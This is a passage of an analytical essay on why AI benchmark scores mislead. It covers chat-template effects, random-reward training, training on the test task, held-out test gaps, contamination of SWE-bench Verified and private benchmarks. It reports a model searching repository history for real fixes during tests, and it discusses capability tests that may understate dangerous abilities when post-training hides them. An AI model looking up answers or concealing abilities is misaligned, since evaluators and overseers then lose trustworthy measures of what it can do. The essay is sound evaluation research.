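Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues use the same threshold for every benchmark and ignore sampling noise, so some of the differences on small tests will be due to chance. The count also doesn't show whether developers report higher scores than outsiders, the comparison most relevant to whether publication inflates scores.

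### What the reporting standards ask for

Two recent projects would put more of the settings on record. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary to accompany a model. It lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages, and each benchmark with its metric and score. Zero-shot results, for which the model saw no solved examples, are in a separate column from results obtained with other kinds of prompting. The developer is supposed to make the prompts available. The summary also has space for footnotes and for risk assessments by third parties.

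Dhar and colleagues filled in sample cards from published information, and the cards vary in completeness. The card for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model shows that it scored 85.1% on the mathematics test GSM8K with eight solved examples and step-by-step reasoning. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base has no metric for six of its eleven benchmarks. It also includes IFEval and a tool-calling test, which developers normally give to post-trained models, but the card format has no dedicated field to show whether the model ran inside a chat template.

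Every Eval Ever, the other project, is a shared data format and a public collection of results, and it supplied the run data for Evaluation Cards. Its entries can describe the configuration in more detail, including the temperature and top-p sampling settings, the token limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. They can also record whether the developer, a third party or both together ran the evaluation. Entries can store results for individual questions too, so an outsider could apply a different rule for refusals and recalculate a score like the one Vals AI published.

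Suppose Anthropic filled in all of this for Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode. A reader would learn that the run used Xhigh effort, along with its harness and token limit, and could repeat the test. To find out whether those were the defaults, the reader would have to look up the product's settings as of launch day, because developers can change them at any time. The fields also wouldn't show whether Anthropic ran a single planned configuration or tried twenty and reported the best result.

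A plan published before the run would distinguish the two, at least if the developer also had to report the outcome. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it is blank throughout the database.

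## How training adapts to the format that is measured

A plan published before a test would show which configuration a developer meant to run on its finished model, but not how the developer had trained the model to do well in that configuration. Choosing among finished variants can only find a high score that one of them already gets, whereas training can produce a model that scores higher.

### From the score back to the weights

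Suppose a developer knows that readers will compare its next model with rivals on a mathematics benchmark. It will publish a score measured with the chat template, so its staff test each checkpoint with the same template during post-training. They keep changes that raise that score and drop changes that help only in plain text, so the training recipe can overfit to the template as well as to the benchmark questions.

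Reinforcement learning ties the model to the template more directly. The model writes several answers to a question, a program rewards the correct ones, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. For a question q and a template T, training tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(q, o)], with the answer o drawn from π_θ(· | T(q))

Here θ is the model's weights, π_θ(· | T(q)) is the probability the model gives to each possible answer when question q is wrapped in template T, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is over questions and answers. The formula doesn't include the same question in plain text or in another company's template, so training changes the model's answers in those formats only because the model uses the same weights for every format.

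A model that learns to check its arithmetic will probably check it in any format. But a model can also learn to write a worked solution when it sees a certain marker, or to stop after putting a number in a box, and those habits may not help in other formats. A score measured in the template reflects both kinds of learning. Separating them requires testing the model in a second format before and after training.

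### Base models that did best with no template

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math base models on five sets of mathematics problems in several prompt formats. One was the R1 template, which DeepSeek had used to train R1-Zero. It describes, in ordinary words, a conversation with an assistant who thinks before answering. Another was a Qwen template, with Qwen's chat markers and a system message asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. A third was just the question.

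The model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 7.9% in the R1 template, 24.2% in the Qwen template and 33.1% with no template. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.0%, 26.5% and 38.2% in the same three formats. Prompting with four solved examples, the traditional method for a base model, gave 19.7% for the smaller model and 23.8% for the larger. Changing the prompt format doesn't change the mathematics a model has learned, so the larger model's R1 score mostly measures how badly that template suits it.

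Other base models did need a template. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response was an attempt at an answer or a continuation of the text. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with the R1 template than without one. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a bare question matched the pretraining format, and a chat template departed from it. They couldn't confirm this without the training data, but they note that Alibaba used question-and-answer pairs from chat models in pretraining.

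### How the baseline creates the gain

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in each of the three formats. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions ended at about 40%, so the size of the improvement depends almost entirely on which starting score a paper reports.

| Format of the starting score | Before training | After training | Apparent gain in points |
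|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | about 40% | 32 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | about 40% | 20 |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | about 40% | 16 |
| Question alone | 33.1% | about 40% | 7 |

(No training run started from the four solved examples. That row shows what a paper would report if it used the traditional baseline.)

In the first row, deleting the template raises the score from 7.9% to 33.1% without any training, which accounts for 25 of the 32 points gained. The other 7 points are the only improvement on what the model could already do. A paper that reported only the rise from 7.9% to 40% would give correct numbers, but most readers would conclude that training had taught the model a great deal of mathematics.

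Liu and colleagues say the template destroys an ability that training then rebuilds, though "hides" might be more accurate, since a template changes no weights. Their results with different training questions fit that reading. With the Qwen template, the best final score came from training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems much easier than the tests. With the R1 template, which suited the model worst, performance levelled off at a lower score when the training questions were narrow. When a model already has the skill and the format is close to familiar, easy problems seem to be enough to bring the skill out.

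*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 50.6% with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. Reinforcement learning raised the lower score, but largely back to the level the model had reached in plain text before that training. The gain is therefore nearly 22 points over the template baseline but close to zero over the plain-text baseline.

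The 72.2% is a doubtful measure of skill because the model had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training. When Wu and colleagues showed it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. They conclude that reinforcement learning was mostly helping the model recall answers inside an unfamiliar format. Reinforcement learning can do more than aid recall, however. On freshly generated arithmetic, the model did better after training with correct rewards than its untrained version did in the best of 16 attempts.

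### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Some of the training runs that Wu and colleagues examined gave rewards at random, and the Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the questions as well. They started from a late checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a coin toss decided whether each one earned a reward.

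In one set of runs, random tokens replaced the question, but the surrounding math prompt stayed, with its instructions to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked last line. In the other set, the entire prompt was random tokens. After 500 updates, every model was tested on the same 200 real arithmetic word problems, always inside the math prompt. Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen and Llama base models.

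| Model | Runs per condition | Score before training | Math prompt kept: average and best | Random tokens only: average and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 20.5% | 17.5%, 68.5% | 20.4%, 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | about 44% | 50.8%, 91.5% | 46.4%, 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 25.5% | 16.6%, 64.0% | 19.6%, 31.5% |

The best OLMo run gained 48 points from training that contained no mathematics and no information about which answers were right. But the average run in that condition lost 3 points, and eight of the 32 fell to 5% or below. The prompt reliably made the score move. Half of the OLMo runs that kept it rose or fell by more than 10 points, and none of the runs without it did. Random rewards push a model in no consistent direction, but the prompt determines which of its habits they affect, and here those were the habits the model would use on the test.

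This is evidence about prompts in general rather than chat templates specifically, because the math prompt is ordinary text with no role markers. The two conditions also differed in more than the prompt, because the strings without it contained no digits and no words from a list that included "answer" and "solve", while the other strings could contain both. Mao and colleagues always tested with the math prompt, so their results can't show whether the lucky runs would have done better in another format.

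They disagree with Wu and colleagues about the cause. They used synthetic test problems, so the models can't simply have recalled leaked answers. They think the training drew out abilities that the models had but weren't using, though they allow that the mechanism could be superficial.

One superficial mechanism is visible in their own data. Some base models solve a problem and then carry on by writing another one, and the grader may take its number from the second. A checkpoint of OLMo 3 from the end of pretraining scored 15.5% under the normal grading. When Mao and colleagues graded only the text before the first blank line or new question, it scored 53%. Two runs with correct rewards brought this checkpoint above 90% under the normal grading. Measured from 15.5%, that is a gain of at least 75 points, about half of which the untrained model could get from a pair of scissors. (The scissors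 are imperfect, since they can also cut off a genuine solution, and Mao and colleagues didn't have the complete trained outputs to apply the same cut throughout.)

### Practising the kind of question

Developers can adapt a model to a test's format long before post-training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. A developer might add instructions and answers to the pretraining data, or rewrite web pages as questions. It might also choose data based on benchmark scores, as the Olmo 3 developers did with their smallest trial models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practices acceptable, or at least impossible to prevent, and don't regard them as cheating.

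To measure its effect, they took 56 base models and split them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, when technical reports had begun to mention such practices. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models pretrained with the same computing power. These estimates come from a regression of accuracy on pretraining computing power that accounts for the accuracy of random guessing and the point at which scores begin to rise above chance.

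They then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Fine-tuning did not wipe out real differences between models. Scores still rose steadily with pretraining compute, and with less scatter than before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the newer models' lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice removed that gap as well.

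Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead over older ones depended on the question format, even without any further training. On MMLU, the lead fell from 7 points to less than one when the researchers scored answers by likelihood, without showing the models the list of options. On ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by likelihood, the newer models had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice, which gave them a lead of 11 or 12 points. The newer models were better at multiple-choice exams, but didn't necessarily know more.

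Training on the test task means training on questions of the same kind as the test's, possibly without any of the test items themselves. It differs from contamination, where the training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. Older models caught up with newer ones on MMLU after training on other benchmarks' questions, which should not have happened if memorised MMLU answers explained the newer models' lead. Removing every copy of a benchmark from the training data would therefore not remove the advantage gained from training on the test task.

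The study covers models up to mid-2024, and its main results come from base models without chat templates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar findings for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The same reasoning should apply to a template, since it is also a feature of the test that developers know in advance, but the researchers didn't vary it. Their remedy also requires fine-tuning every model in the comparison, which outsiders usually can't do for the models in a launch table.

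### The users are at altitude too

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers of later Games didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

People use a chat model through its template every day. If training teaches the model to answer in that format instead of rambling, to stop when it has finished, and to tell the user's words from its own, its benchmark score rises because the product has improved. Developers therefore have strong reason to train for the format their customers use, and an outsider who tests the model in plain text may be measuring something that few of those customers will ever notice.

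Adapting a model to the chat template doesn't always make it worse in other formats. Wu and colleagues' tables include Alibaba's post-trained versions of the Qwen models. Post-training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 40.0% to 72.2% with the chat template, and from 67.6% to 72.8% in plain text. The gain is about six times larger with the template, but the post-trained model does about equally well in both formats. Post-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without it. The published score of either post-trained model is therefore a roughly accurate guide to its plain-text ability on this test, but the improvement measured with the template is misleading.

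Other tests do show a cost. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, blended the base and post-trained versions of 18 open models according to

W = W_base + λ(W_post − W_base)

where W stands for the weights and λ runs from 0, the base model, to 1, the fully post-trained one, in steps of an eighth. They gave the blends 21 language tasks, such as classifying a text or extracting an answer from it, with solved examples in the prompt.

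Nine of the 18 fully post-trained models did worse on these tasks than their base models. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.9 points for Llama 2 70B to a gain of 2.2 for Llama 3.2 1B. The best blend was always below full strength, which is weak evidence on its own because eight of the nine settings are below full strength. But the best values cluster around the middle, which chance wouldn't explain. The best blends were usually worse at chat, winning between 0.9 and 16.6 percentage points fewer AlpacaEval comparisons than the fully post-trained versions.

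İrsoy and colleagues changed the weights, not the template, so part of the loss may come from forgotten knowledge or a chattier style. Still, a company that sorts thousands of documents using a few solved examples per prompt could choose a model for its chat scores and get slightly worse results than with the base model. The losses are at most a few points, far smaller than the template effects in base models.

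A gain in the chat template is worth much more if it extends to the requests people make in that template than if it extends only to the test. Benchmark tables do not distinguish between the two. For example, a model that has learned to put its final number in a box will lose fewer marks on a mathematics exam, but that will not make it better at helping someone write a letter.

### A template written for the test

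Developers can adapt the template without changing the model. In *BlackBox Evaluation Benchmarks required?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes running Qwen3.6-27B through the short version of tool-eval-bench with six different chat templates from the community. The benchmark tests whether a model uses tools such as a calculator or an email program sensibly. The scores were 13, 37, 50, 60, 97 and 100 out of 100.

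The user labelled the template that scored 100 a cheat because it contained instructions that matched particular test items. An instruction not to call a calculator for trivial arithmetic matches the test "Simple Math", and one about using the email tool when a user asks to send or share something matches "Implicit Tool Need". A default system prompt inside a template could raise a score in the same way, and a reader who saw only the score would credit the model.

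The figures don't show that these instructions made the difference. Templates that the user didn't suspect of cheating covered almost the whole range of scores, from 13 to 97, and the one that scored 97 was described as a "random file". Perhaps some of these templates format tools or earlier messages in a way this model handles badly. The entries for 60 and 100 also list the same file path, so either the user copied the wrong path or both scores came from one template. The settings included random sampling, but the post mentions no repeat runs. The post is one person's report about templates that hobbyists share, and isn't evidence of what Alibaba or any other developer does.

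The suspicious instructions are also decent advice, since most people would like an assistant that sends an email when asked and doesn't open a calculator for simple arithmetic. Whether the template is a cheat depends on how the model behaves with tools and requests that the template's writer hadn't seen in the benchmark. The user had noticed a gap between the scores people posted and their models' performance on real coding tasks, but gave no measurements of it.

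The benchmark's developer replied in the thread that the short version is only a quick sanity check, and that the full suite, which now includes GSM8K, MMLU and IFEval, gives a better picture. A longer test makes it harder to write an instruction for every item, but those three benchmarks are public too, so anyone can write a template for them. The user suggested having trusted forum members run black-box benchmarks.

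## What held-out tests show about the gap

The black-box benchmark that the NVIDIA forum user suggested would be a held-out test, because the people tuning a model or a template couldn't see its questions. Researchers use such tests to look for inflated scores, comparing a model's results on public questions with its results on questions that a third party keeps private. An early example is GSM1k (2024), a set of new problems written to match GSM8K.

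The most direct way to measure the effect of publication would be to compare the score a developer publishes with the score it gets in its own tests, but outsiders rarely see the second score. A held-out test is an indirect substitute, in which a third party compares a model's scores on public and unpublished questions. Both scores usually end up on a public leaderboard, so the developer wants both to be high, though it can prepare more easily for the public questions. The third party also tends to run both sets of questions in one configuration, so the comparison misses whatever the developer gains by choosing the effort level or harness for a launch post.

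In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the o3 model had scored over 25% internally on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with "aggressive test-time compute settings", as BusinessGhana reports. The following April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10% for the o3 that OpenAI had released. The higher score probably came from a version with more computing power, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that the problem set had also changed. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference each change caused.

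### Public code and startup code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can fix bugs and add features in real software. Its 1,865 tasks fall into three sets. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects. Another 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, publishes models' scores on them but not the tasks. Scale AI is withholding the other 858, which come from different open-source projects, to check for overfitting later.

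The scores below come from the same harness with a limit of 50 turns. Scale AI adds that the paper's runs had a cost limit of $2 per task. The margins are 95% intervals calculated from the number of tasks.

| Model | Public tasks (731) | Startup tasks (276) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
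| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |

Every score is lower on the startup tasks, but the difference is within the margin of error for Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

The margins of error are wider than the table suggests, because tasks from the same project tend to be similar in difficulty. On some public projects, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. With only 11 projects in the public set, choosing different ones could have changed the scores by several points.

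Newer models show a similar pattern. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied both of Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026. Four models had run on both the public tasks and the startup tasks in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4 fell from 59.1% on the public tasks to 43.4% on the startup tasks, and Meta's Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 each fell by about 10 points. The margins of error on these differences are six or seven points, so Claude Opus 4.6's drop from 51.9% to 47.1% could be chance.

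Other rows in Morph's table compare scores from different setups. Sonnet 4's 42.7% on public tasks comes from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, where the model had 250 turns and no cost limit. Under the paper's tighter limits it scored 17.6%, so the looser limits account for about 25 points of the 33.6-point gap between its public score and its 9.1% on startup tasks.

Some models may also have looked up the answers during the test. Morph describes a report that the benchmark's software environments included each project's full history, which an agent running in mini-swe-agent could search for the real fix. The person who filed the report found that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report in March 2026, but Scale AI hasn't published which leaderboard runs used a fixed version.

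The 858 held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they come from the same sort of open-source projects as the public ones. A large gap between those sets would be harder to explain by differences between startup and open-source code. But Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* says that results on these tasks won't appear on the public leaderboards.

### Problems OpenAI had and hadn't seen

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. The benchmark therefore allows a comparison between material OpenAI has seen and material it hasn't, although almost none of either is public.

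In the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out problems. Only 53 problems were held out, so the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 15 points. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, solving 11 of 20, compared with 7 of the other 28. If access made no difference, the probability of a split at least this unlikely would be about 7%, according to an exact test. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

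An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed no sign of an advantage either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out 20. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, between three and four of the eight would be expected to come from the held-out group. These results are evidence against a very large benefit from access, but they can't rule out a benefit of five or ten points.

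Models from other companies could serve as a control. Anthropic hasn't had OpenAI's access to the problems, so if its models also did better on the ones OpenAI had seen, those problems would probably be easier. However, high scores now leave little room for a gap to show. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 solved 87% of the lower tiers and 88% of Tier 4.

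Fable was tested on a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro was tested on the uncorrected version, so any imbalance in errors between the two groups would have affected the comparison.

The ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles come in public, semi-private and private sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the 120 semi-private tasks in the second version carry some risk of leakage because testers have sent them through companies' commercial interfaces. The 120 private tasks haven't been exposed this way. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version's public games as "materially easier than the private set", so even a model that nobody had tuned to the public games should score lower on the private ones.

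### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. It became a standard benchmark in model launch posts. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

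The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It audited 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One required a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

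The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI audited only the tasks that were difficult for o3. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the error rate, given in *SWE-bench Verified*, was 5% to 10%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

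To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the reference fix, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the task's description and the exact lines that the fix had changed.

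This is strong evidence that the models had seen some tasks in training, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks leaked or how much the leaks raised scores. The company also had little to lose by abandoning the benchmark, since GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, slightly below Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. The examples are still convincing because anyone can compare the models' answers with the public fixes.

Scores have since risen further. Morph lists a developer-reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which leaves about 25 failures. Even if all of those were among the 82 flawed tasks, Fable passed about 57 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the fixes, or become good at guessing what a project's maintainers would expect.

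OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, partly because the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall there. It then audited that benchmark's public tasks also, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. Investigating agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while a separate team of engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, a date given in Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). In September, Scale AI released a validated public set of 642 tasks.

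The audit also makes the gap between public and startup tasks harder to interpret. If the tests for the startup tasks reject correct solutions more often than the tests for the public tasks do, models will score lower on the startup tasks even if they have never seen the public answers. Outsiders can't check this because Scale AI can't legally release the startups' code.

### What could cause a gap

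A model may score higher on public questions than on hidden ones because it saw the public ones in training. The hidden questions may instead be harder, or the developer may have trained the model on tasks more like the public ones. The evaluator or developer may also have chosen a configuration that suits the public set.

Lambert cites an extreme case, an ARC-AGI-3 game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one made by hand. A developer could tailor such a harness to the public games and score much lower on the private ones with the same model.

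| Comparison | Seen in training? | Hidden questions harder? | Trained for similar tasks? | Configuration chosen to suit the public set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2025 results | Possible, though the public projects' licences discourage companies from training on them | Possible | Possible if training favoured open-source code | Unlikely, since both sets used one harness and the same limits |
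| FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro | Possible, but the data show no clear gap | Possible | Unlikely to affect the two groups differently | Unlikely, since Epoch ran both groups |
| ARC-AGI-3, public and private games | Possible | Yes, by design | Possible | Depends on the harness |

These comparisons can also fail to detect the effects of training on the test task and of the chat template, because both can raise scores on public and hidden questions alike. If a template adds eight points to a model's score on both sets, the gap doesn't change. A model can therefore show no gap and still do much worse in another format.

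### Varying the questions and the format

A study of the template has to vary both the questions and the format. The evaluator tests the same model on a public question set and a hidden one, running each set once in the deployed template and once in a plain format.

| Questions | Deployed template | Plain format | Template's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Hidden | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
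| Public minus hidden | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points |

The excess is

(82 − 74) − (70 − 68) = 6 points

On the hidden questions, the template raises the model's score by 2 points, perhaps because a familiar format makes answering easier. In plain text, the model scores 6 points higher on the public questions than on the hidden ones, which could reflect either leaked answers or real differences in difficulty. The remaining 6 points appear only when the public questions are asked in the template. The hypothesis predicts an excess like this if developers tune their models to public questions in the deployed template.

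Chance could also produce the excess. If each set has 500 questions, and a fifth of the model's answers change between right and wrong when the format changes, the 95% margin of error on the excess is about 5.5 points. An excess of 6 points would be barely larger than that. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,800 questions in each set.

Differences in difficulty can also create some excess. If the plain format makes the model miss a tenth of the questions it would get right in the template, its score falls by about 8 points on the public questions and 7 on the hidden ones, an excess of about one point without any tuning. The template may also help more on the public set if more of those questions require a strictly formatted answer.

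Leaked answers could raise or lower the excess. A model trained on the public questions inside chat conversations might reproduce the answers best with the template, which would raise the excess. But the Qwen2.5-Math models did much better on leaked problems without their template, and that kind of leak would reduce the excess or make it negative. A zero excess could therefore mean that the two effects cancelled out.

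An evaluator could deal with several of these problems in advance by writing one large pool of questions and publishing a random half. The two halves would then be equally difficult on average. Models finished before publication should show no excess beyond chance, and if later models showed one, publication would be a likely cause. The evaluator should also try several plain formats, because a bad one would exaggerate the template's advantage, and should keep the token limit and reasoning setting the same throughout.

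Outsiders could run this study on open models using their own computers, which would also keep the hidden questions private. For most commercial models, only the developer can turn the template off. Even a clear excess wouldn't reveal its cause, since a developer might have used the public questions in its private tests for months without thinking about the launch.

### Private questions and a public design

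*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The paper defines content as the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is an account of what the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues model their approach on the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Secrecy is harder to maintain with a commercial AI model, because testing it requires sending the full exam to the developer's servers, whereas a student remembers only part of an exam. Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep replacing hidden questions and to limit how often each is used.

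Keeping a benchmark's questions private makes it harder to check. OpenAI could audit the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks because it could read them. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors that Epoch later corrected. Publishing the questions lets outsiders point to ones they suspect are flawed, but it doesn't guarantee a good test, since SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit appeared.

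People must also trust whoever holds the questions. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, also sells training data to clients, and that data could resemble its tests. They regard the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long tested face recognition systems on secret images, as more neutral because it has no commercial stake in the results. A company that pays for a private benchmark may also receive questions its rivals can't see, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Epoch has said that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders can't check that from the scores.

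Private benchmarks limit access mainly for small developers and academic researchers. They can run a public benchmark themselves and study each mistake, but with a private one they depend on the evaluator to test their model and may receive only a score. Truong and colleagues would publish enough about the design for outsiders to criticise it, but that won't help a researcher find out why a model failed a particular question.

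Their proposal to hide the scoring rules as well as the questions is less convincing. They argue that a fixed public rule, like the one Chatbot Arena uses to turn votes into scores, gives developers something to tune for. But if outsiders can't see how a program extracts answers, they can't tell whether a model lost marks because it didn't know the answer or because it put the answer letter in the wrong place.

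The proposal from Truong and colleagues doesn't make clear whether the chat template counts as content or design. They count prompts as content, but they also praise HELM, a public benchmark suite from Stanford, for documenting its prompt formatting as part of its design. Publishing the template, token limit and answer format would let outsiders reproduce the setup with their own questions, but developers might tune their models to it. Drawing the format at random for each test, like the tasks in the proposal's game, would limit that risk.

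## Why safety tests can reward a low score

Hidden questions and randomly drawn formats guard against a developer that prepares too well for a test, as it might for a coding benchmark, where a high score helps sell the model. But the developer may gain by preparing too little for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A high score on a dangerous-capability test like this can oblige the company to add expensive safeguards, limit who may use the model or delay the launch.

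Developers run safety tests mostly in private, on biology, chemistry, hacking and AI research. A team that uses a private test to steer training wants an accurate result, but one that uses it to decide whether a model needs costly safeguards may prefer a low score.

### How a score comes out too low

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model to show the most it can do. It can be weak without anyone cheating. The team can leave out a useful tool, allow only one attempt, or stop improving the prompt once the score is well below the level that would cause trouble.

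Allowing more attempts can by itself raise a score a great deal. A model that solves a task in 15% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher figure is the better guide to risk if a user can easily tell which attempt worked.

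A company can also run a test several times and pick the lowest score instead of the highest. Suppose it must add safeguards to any model that scores at least 50%, and a model's true average is 52% with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. A single run will fall below the threshold about a quarter of the time. If the staff run the test three times and use the lowest score, that score will fall below the threshold 58% of the time. No published evidence shows a developer doing this.

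Companies also have reasons to want these scores to be accurate. A developer that misses a dangerous capability may face a disaster and the lawsuits that follow. A high score can also be good advertising, since customers who defend computer networks want a model that finds security flaws well. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 included cybersecurity and biology scores, measured on the less restricted Mythos. A company may therefore want the same ability to look impressive in a launch post and manageable in a risk assessment.

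### Which version to test

A developer can run a dangerous-capability test on at least four versions of a model. One is the helpful-only model, which the company trains to follow instructions without refusing and keeps for internal use.

| Version | What a test of it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Knowledge and skills from before assistant training | It does badly on long tasks because it hasn't learned to carry out instructions |
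| Helpful-only model | Roughly what someone could get from the model if its refusals failed | The testers may not try hard enough, or the model may still hold back |
| Released model in its chat template | Which requests the model refuses and how well it handles the rest | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Whole product with safeguards | What a user can get past the filters and monitoring | It doesn't show what a thief could do with the weights |

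A model that behaves safely inside the chat template may not do so in other formats. A good safety result for the released model therefore needs to be paired with a capability test, and safety researchers disagree about whether that test should include the base model.

Post-training can teach a model to stop displaying an ability without removing it. For example, trainers who wanted a chess program to put up a good fight but always lose would reward it for making them work hard and punish it for winning. The program might become a stronger player while its results made it look weaker. Only a test from before this training, or one that somehow undid the training, would reveal the difference between its ability and its results.

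Format is another reason to look at the base model. Chess games mostly appear in training data as lists of moves, so a model may play better when it continues such a list than when a user asks it for a move in a chat. If an ability comes mainly from pretraining, a test that resembles the pretraining text may bring out more of it.

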